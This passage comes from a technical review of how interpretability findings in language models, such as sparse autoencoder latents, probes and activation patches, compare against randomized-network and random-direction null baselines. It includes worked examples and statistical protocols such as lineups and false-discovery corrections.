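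For text, token identity is one obvious structure in the input. In every version except the control, each occurrence of a token starts with the same embedding, and the residual stream carries that embedding forward while random layers add to it. Different occurrences of a token should therefore have similar activations, as in the cluster model, but grouped by token instead of topic.

The example latents for the 6.9-billion-parameter model fit this account. The researchers show three for each of the three randomized versions, and each of the nine responds to a single token in its top three examples. One responds to "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, simulators or sports shoes. Another responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A third responds to "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Each latent's examples have little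 in common in meaning, so a reader who named the third latent "journalism" from its first example would be wrong.

One of the three latents from the trained network, in layer 0, is just as simple and responds to "Security". Another, in layer 8, is closer to a topic latent because it responds to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

The automatic descriptions are often less clear than the patterns they describe. For example, Llama described the "Stark" latent as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. A better explainer would probably have named the token, which might have raised the randomized networks' scores further.

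### Measuring dependence on single tokens

To measure how closely a latent is tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues added up its activation on each distinct token in its top-scoring examples. If *pₜ* is the share of the total that falls on token *t*, the entropy of these shares is

*H* = −Σ *pₜ* log *pₜ*

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

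In the trained networks, average entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens. In the randomized networks, entropy was usually lower and did not rise in this way. The control's entropy was high throughout, as expected if firing were unrelated to the token.

Entropy therefore has to be interpreted together with the automated score. In the control, latents had high entropy and low scores. In the randomized networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description predicted its activations. The trained network also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, which fired on many different words but whose descriptions still predicted where they fired. These latents are the best evidence in the experiment that training created something a random network lacks, but an average over 100 latents does not show them.

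Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical prose would have zero entropy, although the network must use the surrounding text to tell it apart from other uses of "the". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which had already compared a one-layer network with a random version, found many such latents in the trained network. One of its larger autoencoders had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

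### A one-layer network with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a much smaller transformer with a single layer, and their autoencoders decomposed the activations of that layer's 512 neurons. For the random version, they shuffled the entries within each trained weight matrix. Each shuffled matrix contains the same numbers as the original, so any difference in the results must come from their arrangement.

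The autoencoder trained on the shuffled network also found many single-token latents, including ones for "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as code or LaTeX. The researchers could not find sensible interpretations for these latents, and they concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

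They reached this conclusion by looking through the latents, whereas a blinded annotator had rated 412 activation ranges for their comparison of latents with neurons in the trained network. Knowing which latents came from the shuffled network could have made the researchers less willing to find a pattern. Heap and colleagues say that automated scores also separated the trained and random one-layer networks, and consider this consistent with the larger gap in their own small models.

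Both studies report that many of the latents an autoencoder finds in a random network respond to a single token. Bricken and colleagues set these aside and asked whether the remaining latents made sense, whereas an average automated score weights all latents equally. If a random network has mostly single-token latents, its average score can be high even if nobody can interpret the rest.

A shortage of latents is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap in small models. The gap does narrow as models get larger and their autoencoders gain latents. With 64 latents per entry, an autoencoder has about 33,000 latents for the smallest Pythia model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger autoencoders could give every token its own latent. However, Heap and colleagues also trained autoencoders with only about 4,000 latents on the billion-parameter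 model, allowing four to be active at once. Their reconstruction scores differed clearly from those of the standard autoencoders, but their automated scores were similar on both trained and randomized networks.

Where activations are measured may also matter. The residual stream includes the token's embedding, whereas the neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied lie inside the layer, after a random transformation and a ReLU. Neither study varied the measurement location separately, so its effect is unknown.

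Bricken and colleagues also found single-token latents in the trained network, especially with small autoencoders. Where a small autoencoder had one latent that fired on every word-initial "P", larger ones had several that fired on "P" in different contexts. They suggest that a small autoencoder merges these more specific features. A single-token latent in a trained network could therefore be a coarse summary of learned structure or a copy of the input, and its top examples alone are not enough to tell which.

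### Probes on random networks

The same problem arises for probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, begins with a randomly initialized BERT and 300 film reviews. Some principal components of the network's activations correlated at *p* < 0.05 with whether a review was positive. The researchers deliberately did not correct for testing many components, and they do not expect these correlations to survive a correction. A probe on the same network also predicted sentiment with some success.

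They propose to replace the usual comparison with guessing by a comparison with many random networks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the full analysis on the trained network and record a result *T*, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomize the network *B* times and repeat the analysis on each random version.
3. Count the random versions whose result is at least as high as *T*.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + this count)/(*B* + 1).

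With *B* = 100, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If *p* is at or below the chosen threshold, the trained network's result would be unusual for a random network.

For sentiment, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 reviews, using each review's average activation at each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the network, although the advantage tended to grow in later layers. If the significance threshold was 0.05, at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one at each layer. Someone who compared the probes only with guessing could have reported finding sentiment in every layer.

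For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than it was over a simple majority guess. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Random layers preserve enough about a word for a probe to recognize it, and that is often enough to predict its part of speech because many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs. The comparison with random networks therefore estimates how much training adds to information that is available without it.

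In the last experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 standard deviations. Random networks of this kind give very similar results, so even a modest improvement can be many standard deviations. The 45 per cent partly reflects training, because the embeddings are trained. This null therefore tests only what the later layers add, not whether the model as a whole had learned geography.

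### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such tests as part of a broader statistical view. An explanation is a simplified model of the network that should answer certain questions about it. If *q* is a question, *D* measures the error in an answer and μ is the distribution from which the questions come, the quality of an explanation *e* is its average error:

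*L*(*e*) = average over *q* from μ of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer *e* predicts)

For a latent, *e* might be "fires on bridges", and each question might be whether the latent fires on a particular sentence. Someone who reads only the ten top-scoring sentences has chosen a μ that contains only ten questions. "Bridges", "landmarks" and "famous structures in cities" may then fit equally well, although their predictions for the rest of the data set would differ.

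Statisticians call this kind of problem non-identifiable because several incompatible answers fit the available evidence. The researchers consider it a deeper problem than false positives. Their minimal example is a network that makes two internal copies, A and B, of an input bit and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. The descriptions "the network uses A" and "the network uses B" fit the output equally well, and more data of the same sort would not decide between them. Setting A and B separately resolves the question by showing that the output responds to both. A comparison with random networks could show that the circuit is unusual, but not which description is right.

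The framework is not intended for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. On that view, researchers can read top examples to get an idea of what a latent does, but they need a null baseline if they present that idea as a finding.

### Patterns in the data and features of the model

Apollo Research's post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods such as sparse autoencoders are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. Features of the activations describe statistical structure in the vectors, while features of the model are the variables that the network's computations depend on.

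In one of the post's examples, a network receives two numbers that always fall on a complicated curve, but it processes them as if they were independent. Someone who studies the activations will find the curve and may think it is important to the network. A random-network baseline helps guard against this mistake, because the curve would probably show up in a random network too.

Other examples in the post are harder to catch with this baseline. Suppose ten neurons approximate *x*², and the next layer reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. The other directions contain by-products that nothing later uses, but these depend on trained weights, so they could differ clearly from anything in a random network. Apollo Research expects that if many such computations share a layer, the top examples of unused directions will also look related to particular subtasks. Beating a randomized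 network therefore shows that training affected a pattern, but not that the network relies on it.

The way an autoencoder divides up the data can also mislead. For example, later layers might use an object's colour and shape separately, in data containing red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. An autoencoder with four latents can assign one to each combination, so that only one is active at a time. Separate latents for colour and shape would need two active at once, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. The "red square" latent would then have coherent top examples even though the network never uses that combination as a unit.

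These examples show what could go wrong but don't establish how often it does. One commenter on the post finds them plausible but says they don't justify its title, because a layer's activations contain what the network needs for its prediction and so remain a good place to start. Another commenter tried the *x*² example and recovered the correct direction by analysing gradients, which depend on how later layers use the activations and so provided information that the activations alone did not.

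The random-network results can also be read less pessimistically. A random transformer represents which token it received, so an autoencoder that finds single-token latents is describing that representation correctly. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks. On this reading, a high average score is not enough to show learned concepts, because latents that can be described by a word list also score well. Their 4,000-latent autoencoders scored similarly despite differing in reconstruction, which supports the view that the scoring method accounts for part of the overlap.

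If so, trained and random networks should differ more clearly when the concepts do not match input tokens. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. No single token stands for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, so a network cannot represent one just by copying its input. Heap and colleagues caution that board games and language also differ in other ways.

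Bricken and colleagues tested whether their latents reflect the model or only the data by examining how the latents affect next-token predictions. Their autoencoder was trained without the weights that convert the layer's activations into those predictions, so they argue that if a latent's effect on the predictions makes sense, the model must be the reason. Claude predicted which tokens each latent or neuron would make more likely, using descriptions based only on where it fired. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The comparison did not include random directions, so it does not show how close to 74 per cent Claude would get for arbitrary directions in the same trained network.

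## Interventions compared with random directions

Apollo Research's examples involve patterns that a layer's activations contain but the network does not use. A direction's top-scoring examples, however coherent, cannot show that the network uses the direction. They depend only on the layers up to the one the activations come from, so replacing the weights of every later layer with random ones would not change them.

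In practice, activations seem to contain much that the network barely uses. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained one sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small in the usual way, to reconstruct a layer's activations. They trained another to preserve the network's predictions and its activations in later layers. The first had 69 latents active per token, while the second had 37 and did slightly less damage to the predictions. The usual method evidently uses many latents for patterns that matter little to the output. The second autoencoder's latents were also at least as interpretable as the first's.

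### What equal norm controls for

To find out whether a direction matters to the output, researchers change the activation and let the rest of the network run. For a direction *v* of length one, there are three common interventions:

- Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, leaving *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*.
- Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction, giving *a* + α*v*.
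- Activation patching replaces input B's score on the direction with input A's, giving *a*_B + (*a*_A · *v* − *a*_B · *v*)*v*.

A large enough change to an activation will disrupt almost any output. Steering with a random vector of the same length controls for the size of the change, which is easiest to judge relative to the activation's norm. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of how traits pass between successive language models, used doses from 0.23 to 1.39 times the layer's average norm. At the highest dose, the added vector is longer than the average activation, and the researchers report it only to locate the point where the output breaks down. They used a single random vector as the control, so they cannot show how much the effect varies between random directions.

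In ablation and patching, the size of the change also depends on the activation. In a layer with 768 units, ablating a random direction typically changes the activation by only about 1/√768, or 1/28, of its length. Ablating a learned direction on which the input scores highly may change the activation much more, and could have a bigger effect for that reason alone. A fair control has to match the size of the change as well as the length of the vector.

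### Equal effects on the output

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* matches interventions by their effect instead of their norm. The experiment used latents from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, and the null was an autoencoder with random weights. The researchers measured an intervention's strength by how much it changed the network's next-token predictions, using the average KL divergence between the predictions with and without it. They compared only interventions of equal strength, because a very strong one can force the same output every time, which is trivial to describe.

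The outcome was how well a description *z* fitted the text that the altered network produced:

*S* = average of log *p*(*z* | altered text) − log *p*(*z* | ordinary text)

A language model supplied the probabilities, so *S* is high if the altered text makes the description more likely. Learned latents scored higher than random ones, especially under stronger interventions. The paper plots this gap but doesn't give a number for it. Since the strengths were equal, the gap shows only that the effects of learned latents are easier to describe, not that they are larger.

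Latents with high fuzzing scores, which depend on where a latent fires, had slightly lower intervention scores on average. One latent made the network produce words related to reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple description. A researcher who kept only latents with coherent top examples could discard some that have the clearest effects.

### Sensitivity to feature directions

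Other experiments test whether a network responds more strongly to feature directions than to arbitrary ones. The answer has already changed once because of the choice of null baseline. *Interim research report activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that moving a GPT-2 activation towards another real activation changed the output more than moving it in a random direction. However, a step from *a* towards *a*′ adds a multiple of *a*′ − *a*, so it removes part of *a*, whereas a random step does not.

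*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified this flaw and proposed a random baseline that does not use the original activation. A later note on the first report concedes that baseline effects may explain most of the difference. The new baseline also removed an apparent anomaly, in which sparse autoencoder reconstruction errors had seemed to disturb the output far too much for their size.

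Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used better controls. They took activations from layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B for the last token of 30 short web texts and rotated each one towards a direction *d* by an angle α, keeping its norm constant:

*a*(α) = cos(α) *a* + sin(α) ‖*a*‖ *d*

Here *d* has length one and is perpendicular to *a*. The researchers measured the distance between the altered and original activations at the second-to-last layer. This distance stays near zero for small angles and then rises, a pattern called an activation plateau. They defined the edge of the plateau as the angle at which the distance reaches a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the maximum distance produced by the less responsive direction.

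Their main learned directions were contrastive. Each was the average difference in activations within at least 30 matched pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Their strictest null was the average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. These random-difference directions tend to lie in the same high-variance parts of the space as real activations, but no concept links the pairs.

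For two contrastive directions, wealth and gender, the network's response exceeded its median response to ten random directions in at least 63 per cent of the texts at every angle. This result alone does not show that they are features, because the network can respond strongly to a direction just because it overlaps with a few others that produce strong responses. The main test was therefore whether the network responds more to two directions separately than to mixtures of them.

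The researchers summarized this with an exponent *p*. If *p* is 2, a mixture reaches the edge of the plateau as easily as either direction alone, after correcting for how sensitive each one is. If *p* is greater than 2, the mixture needs a larger rotation. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the sine of the required angle is multiplied by 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*). The last column of this table is calculated from this factor.

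| Directions | Mean *p* | 95% interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO (found by maximizing the effect on a later layer) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |
| Top principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |

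The contrastive directions clearly differ from all three nulls, but the difference is modest. The difference also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. When the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, *p* fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The evidence for autoencoder latents is narrower, since it comes from one model and the 33 most active latents, which may not be typical. *Finding features in transformers* reports related experiments on three models, in which contrastive directions ended the plateau at much smaller perturbations than random directions or autoencoder latents did.

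The modest size could be due to imperfect estimates of the features. In an artificial network with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But a high *p* does not establish that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximize *p* and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

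### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also produce exactly the expected output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden neurons have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ − 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The third neuron carries the number to the output. The first also contains it but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but has the same value, zero, for every ordinary input. Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along *v* = (1, −1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected neuron with the dormant one:

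1. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Their scores on *v* are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The difference, 4/√2, comes entirely from the disconnected neuron.
3. The patch adds 4/√2 times *v*, which is (2, −2, 0), and the activation becomes (3, −2, 1).
4. The output is −2 × (−2) + 1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5.

The neuron that normally carries the number still has the value 1. The patch used a difference in the disconnected neuron to switch on the dormant one. Patching either of these neurons alone would have no effect. Ablating *v* would be misleading too, because it turns (5, 0, 5) into (2.5, 2.5, 5), which gives an output of 0.

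Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The network's task is to finish a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then has John giving someone a bottle of milk. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had traced the information about which name comes first to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The block of neurons in layer 8 seemed to play no part, but the researchers searched it for a direction along which a patch would make the network favour the repeated name, "John".

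The patch they found reduced the correct name's average lead, the difference between the network's scores for the two names, by 46.7 per cent. Patching the whole block increased the lead by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights cancel, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. It reduced the lead by 140.7 per cent, so the other name scored higher on average, and by 127.5 per cent after a similar removal.

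They then repeated the search with random weights in the block. To keep the network working, they left the real block in place and added only the change that the patch caused in the random block. The search found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect in the real block is no evidence that the block had learned anything about the names. This null was informative because it repeated the whole search in a component with no learned information. Comparison with a random direction of equal norm would probably not have revealed the problem, because a direction optimized to change the output should easily have a larger effect than one drawn at random.

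Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Geiger is an author of both papers.) They regard these effects as ordinary facts about representations spread over many neurons. In the copying network, they apply the removal check to the third neuron, which plainly carries the number. The patched output falls from 5 to 1.8, so a correct explanation would fail the check.

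That calculation uses the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length of about 0.45. A patch swaps the two scores only if the direction has length one, and rescaling the remaining part to length one restores the output to 5. The same is true of the suspicious direction, so this example cannot show whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The patch reversed the network's preference in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several attention heads share the signal, so a change in one component can matter without reversing the answer. They also found patches in the larger GPT-2 XL that changed which fact the network recalled, but Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's team fitted and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. The random-weights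 experiment still shows that researchers can find effective patches in a component that has learned nothing.

### Combining coherence and causal effect

In the table below, a direction is "coherent" if its top examples show a clearer pattern than those of random directions. It is "causal" if changing the activation along it affects the output more than a change of the same size along a random direction.

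| Top examples | Intervention | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Causal | The network may use the direction for the concept, provided that the effect fits the description and does not come from a dormant pathway. |
| Coherent | Not causal | The activations contain the pattern. The network may not use it, or other directions may carry the same information. |
| Not coherent | Causal | The direction can influence the output. Its effects may be easier to describe than its inputs, or the intervention may have activated a dormant pathway. |
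| Not coherent | Not causal | There is no reason to single out this direction, at least for the data and outcome tested. |

The network may not use a direction even if it is coherent and causal. In the copying network, inputs with large *x* score highest on *v*, and patching along *v* changes the output exactly as expected. The direction is coherent because of the disconnected neuron and has a causal effect because of the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions where all the relevant information must pass, such as the residual stream, so that no earlier component can bypass the patch. They also recommend checking which components write to the direction on ordinary inputs. In GPT-2, the attention heads already known to carry the name information wrote to the residual-stream direction, while the block in layer 8 contributed little to it until the researchers applied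 their patch.

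## How to design and analyse a null comparison

Whether a direction's top-scoring examples look more coherent than those of random directions depends on how the researcher draws the random directions, who judges the examples and how many directions they judge. Suppose the researcher wants to test the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A fair comparison has seven steps:

1. Draw a random sample of latents without looking at their top examples.
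2. Draw null directions that share every property of the latents except the one under test.
3. Score the same inputs on both, and give each null direction a threshold that makes it fire as often as a latent.
4. Collect examples from both in the same way, including some from lower in the ranking and some from a second corpus.
5. Add a few directions that detect a known concept.
6. Remove the labels, shuffle the sets and give them to the judges.
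7. Compare the groups, counting each direction once.

Before step 6, the researcher should write down which results would support the claim and which would count against it. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) set such a rule for 16 tests. The paper would keep its title if learned latents significantly outperformed random ones in at least 12 tests, and would instead attribute its results to a weighting scheme if random latents performed within noise of learned ones in at least 8.

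### Matching the null directions

Each null keeps some properties of the learned directions and removes others. If the learned directions do better than the null, the properties it kept cannot explain the difference.

| Null | How to draw it | What it keeps | What a win for the learned directions shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Independent normal entries, divided by the vector's length | Length | They beat arbitrary directions, perhaps only because they have high variance |
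| Covariance-matched | A normal vector with the covariance of the activations | Length and the preference for high-variance directions | High variance alone does not explain the result |
| Rotated basis | One random rotation of all the learned directions | Lengths and the angles between directions | Their orientation relative to the data matters |
| Shuffled labels | The same fitting procedure on permuted labels | The data and the fitting procedure | The fitting procedure alone does not explain the result |
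| Shuffled weights | A new autoencoder, trained on a network with shuffled weights | The architecture, the weight values and the fitting procedure | Training the network mattered |

To draw a covariance-matched direction, subtract the mean activation μ from a large sample of activations *aⱼ*, multiply each by its own random normal number *gⱼ* and add up the results:

*v* = *g*₁(*a*₁ − μ) + *g*₂(*a*₂ − μ) + …

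The last step in drawing a random direction is to divide *v* by its length. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) instead estimated the mean and covariance of 32,000 activations and drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* subtracted one of these artificial activations from another, which cancels the mean and leaves a direction.

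The choice between these first two nulls can matter a lot. In the earlier example with 100 topics in 768 dimensions, a covariance-matched direction has about 56 per cent of its squared length in the 99 dimensions that separate the topics, compared with 13 per cent for an isotropic one. This raises *r* from 1 to about 2.1, and the best-placed topic supplies about seven of the top ten examples instead of five. An isotropic null is therefore too easy to beat if the learned directions merely follow high variance.

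A covariance-matched null can fail when a few coordinates have enormous activations. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found this in Llama and Qwen models, where nearly all the null directions pointed along the same few coordinates. The top examples for these null directions may then all be full stops. Such a null is too hard to beat if judges accept "all full stops" as a pattern, and too easy if they look only for topics. The paper's main remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and recompute both the learned and the null directions. The standard deviations should come from text with the same format and positions, excluding the few tokens with extreme activations. The paper warns that no single repair works if one direction really dominates the space.

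A rotated basis differs from an isotropic null only when the researcher scores a whole set of directions, for example by counting the distinct concepts the set covers. Each rotated direction is uniformly random on its own, but rotation preserves the angles between directions. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation can make every neuron respond to several features while the features' directions stay perpendicular.

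A direction fitted to labels needs a null that has gone through the same fitting. For a learned direction that averages the activation differences *dᵢ* within *n* matched pairs of texts, *SteerCheck* gives each difference a random sign εᵢ and averages again:

*v* = (ε₁*d*₁ + ε₂*d*₂ + … + εₙ*dₙ*)/*n*

The random signs rarely balance exactly. With 25 pairs, their average is typically about 0.2 from zero, so the null direction keeps about a fifth of what the pairs have in common and is slightly too hard to beat. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compared a shuffled-label null with a covariance-matched one in an intervention experiment and found the shuffled-label null stricter, because it tests whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect.

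Null directions also need to fire about as often as the latents they are compared with. A threshold does not change a direction's top ten examples, but it determines which other examples count as activating. If null directions fire more often than the latents, their weaker examples come from further down the ranking, where patterns are weaker, and the null is too easy to beat. If they fire less often, all their examples come from the extreme tail and the null is too hard to beat. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* used one threshold for a whole random autoencoder. The random and trained autoencoders had similar average numbers of active latents (122.6 and 127.8), but the random autoencoder's median was only 50, and 11 per cent of its latents never fired in the calibration sample. Setting a separate threshold for each direction avoids this problem. For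 a latent that fires on 0.2 per cent of tokens, the threshold for the matching null direction is the 99.8th percentile of that direction's own scores.

Both groups also need the same inputs, the same rule for removing duplicates and the same *k*. Using a narrower corpus for the null directions would make their examples more alike and the null too hard to beat. Giving them a longer list can make the null easier or harder to beat, because the most common topic's share falls but it becomes easier to find three examples with something in common.

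A researcher who displays the best 20 of 1,000 latents should compare them with the best 20 of 1,000 null directions. When comparing autoencoders, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes one factor at a time. If another property changes as a result, such as the number of latents that ever fire, the paper matches it across the autoencoders before comparing them.

### Blinded readers and lineups

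The simplest test is to show readers unlabelled sets of examples and ask whether each has a pattern. Statisticians face the same problem when they have to decide whether the structure an analyst sees in a plot is real. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposed two protocols, both of which use null plots made from data with no structure.

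In the first protocol, called the Rorschach after the inkblot test, an analyst looks through null plots and reports any discoveries. All of these discoveries are false, so their frequency measures how readily this analyst sees patterns in this kind of data. An analyst who knew that every plot was null might stop looking, so the administrator includes the real plot with a known probability. If the top examples of null directions replace the null plots, the protocol estimates *p*₀, the rate at which a reader finds a pattern when there is no concept to detect.

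The second protocol, the lineup, tests a single direction. It takes its name from the police lineup, in which a witness has to pick out a suspect from a row of people:

1. Collect the top ten examples for the learned direction.
2. Do the same for 19 null directions.
3. Put the 20 lists in random order.
4. Ask a reader who has seen none of them to pick the list that differs most from the others.

If the learned direction is no different from the null directions, the reader picks its list from the 20 with probability 1/20, so a correct pick has a *p*-value of 0.05. The reader doesn't have to explain the choice. nullabor's *The line-up protocol* documents an R function that builds such lineups, with 20 data sets by default.

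For lists of text, the researcher could ask the reader to pick the list with the most specific shared property rather than the "most different" list, because a list made up entirely of full stops would stand out more than one about cooking. The probability of picking the learned list by luck is still 1/20, since the reader does not know which list it is. Researchers who have already studied a latent's examples cannot be the readers. Buja and colleagues allow analysts to test themselves only once for the same reason.

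If several readers see the lineup, Buja and colleagues calculate the probability that at least *k* of *K* readers would pick the real plot by luck. For two of five readers, this is about 0.02. The calculation treats readers as independent, but people who see the same lists tend to notice the same oddities. If readers always agreed, the probability that they would all pick the learned list by luck would be 1/20, however many there were. In a lineup described in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014), 12 of 72 observers picked the real plot. The reported *p*-value was 0.0077, whereas independent choices would give about 0.0002. Shared reactions to the same plots probably account for much of the difference.

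It is therefore better to assign additional readers to additional directions. With 50 latents, each in its own lineup with fresh null directions and its own reader, the expected number of lucky picks is 2.5, and the chance of six or more is about 4 per cent. But each lineup requires someone to read 200 examples, and a failure to pick the latent may be the reader's fault. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) note in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* that a lineup's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, can depend on the viewer's skill.

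### Intruder tasks and predictions

In an intruder task, the judge picks the example that does not belong, without having to describe what the others share. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose used four 32-token passages that activate a latent and one of the same length that activates other latents but not this one. They marked the active tokens in the four and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time.

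The two researchers did the human version themselves, on 105 latents from a small language model. They were right 64 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent when the passages came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the latents and below 30 per cent on one in seven.

Random directions should also score above 20 per cent, so these results do not show how much better the latents are. Suppose three of a random direction's four examples are cooking questions, the fourth is about football, and the intruder is not about cooking either. A judge who guesses between the two passages that are not about cooking will be right half the time. The marks may also reveal the intruder, because active tokens are sometimes adjacent, while the randomly chosen tokens marked in the intruder rarely are. The proper baseline is therefore the judge's accuracy on null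 directions, with passages and marks chosen in the same way.

Prediction tasks, such as the detection test described earlier, need the same baseline. Prediction and intruder tasks both give each direction a graded score, so they usually need fewer directions to distinguish two groups than a yes-or-no question about patterns does.

### From counts to evidence

Let *p*_L be the share of learned directions for which judges report a pattern. Seeing a pattern multiplies the odds that an unlabelled set came from a learned direction by

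P(pattern | learned) / P(pattern | null) = *p*_L/*p*₀

In the BERT study, this ratio is 0.80/0.82, or 0.98, so a pattern says almost nothing about which kind of direction produced it.

The two rates also give a minimum for the share of learned directions that differ from the null. Suppose that some share *m* of the learned directions detect a concept and the rest behave like null directions. Even if every direction in the first group shows a pattern, *p*_L can be at most *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*₀, and so

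*m* ≥ (*p*_L − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀)

If the rate were 90 per cent for learned directions and 80 per cent for the null, at least half of the learned directions would have to differ from the null, although the ratio of the two rates is only 1.125. A researcher could therefore have good evidence about the learned directions as a group but very little about any particular one.

A graded score allows a test of a single direction, with the formula that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses for randomized networks. If *b* of *B* null directions score at least as high as the learned one, the *p*-value is

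*p* = (1 + *b*)/(*B* + 1)

Adding 1 keeps the false-positive rate from exceeding the chosen threshold. A successful lineup is the case *B* = 19 and *b* = 0.

Testing many latents will produce some low *p*-values by chance. In an autoencoder with 73,728 latents, about 74 would reach *p* = 0.001 even if none differed from the null. Bonferroni's correction, the strictest in common use, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With *B* null directions, *p* cannot be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1), so applying the correction to a threshold of 0.05 would require nearly 1.5 million null directions here. This is feasible only for automated scores that take little compute.

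A more lenient correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *i* at which the *p*-value is at most *i* × *q* divided by the number of tests, where *q* is the tolerated share. With 1,000 latents, 999 null directions and *q* = 10 per cent, the researcher can report ten latents if each beats every null direction, or 20 if each beats all but one. Fewer than ten can never be reported, because no *p*-value can be below 0.001. A single comparison between two groups does not need this correction.

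For yes-or-no judgements, the number of directions needed in each group depends heavily on the null rate. The figures below give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

| Null rate | Learned rate | Directions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | about 900 |
| 80% | 90% | about 200 |
| 50% | 90% | about 20 |
| 30% | 70% | about 25 |

With 25 neuron sets and 33 random-direction sets, the BERT study would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference between rates of 80 and 90 per cent. Making the task harder, so that fewer null directions pass, can save more effort than recruiting more readers.

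A nonsignificant difference does not establish that two groups are equal. To claim that they are equal, the researcher has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference lies within it. If the margin is 10 percentage points and the true rate is 80 per cent in both groups, the researcher needs about 275 directions per group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this.

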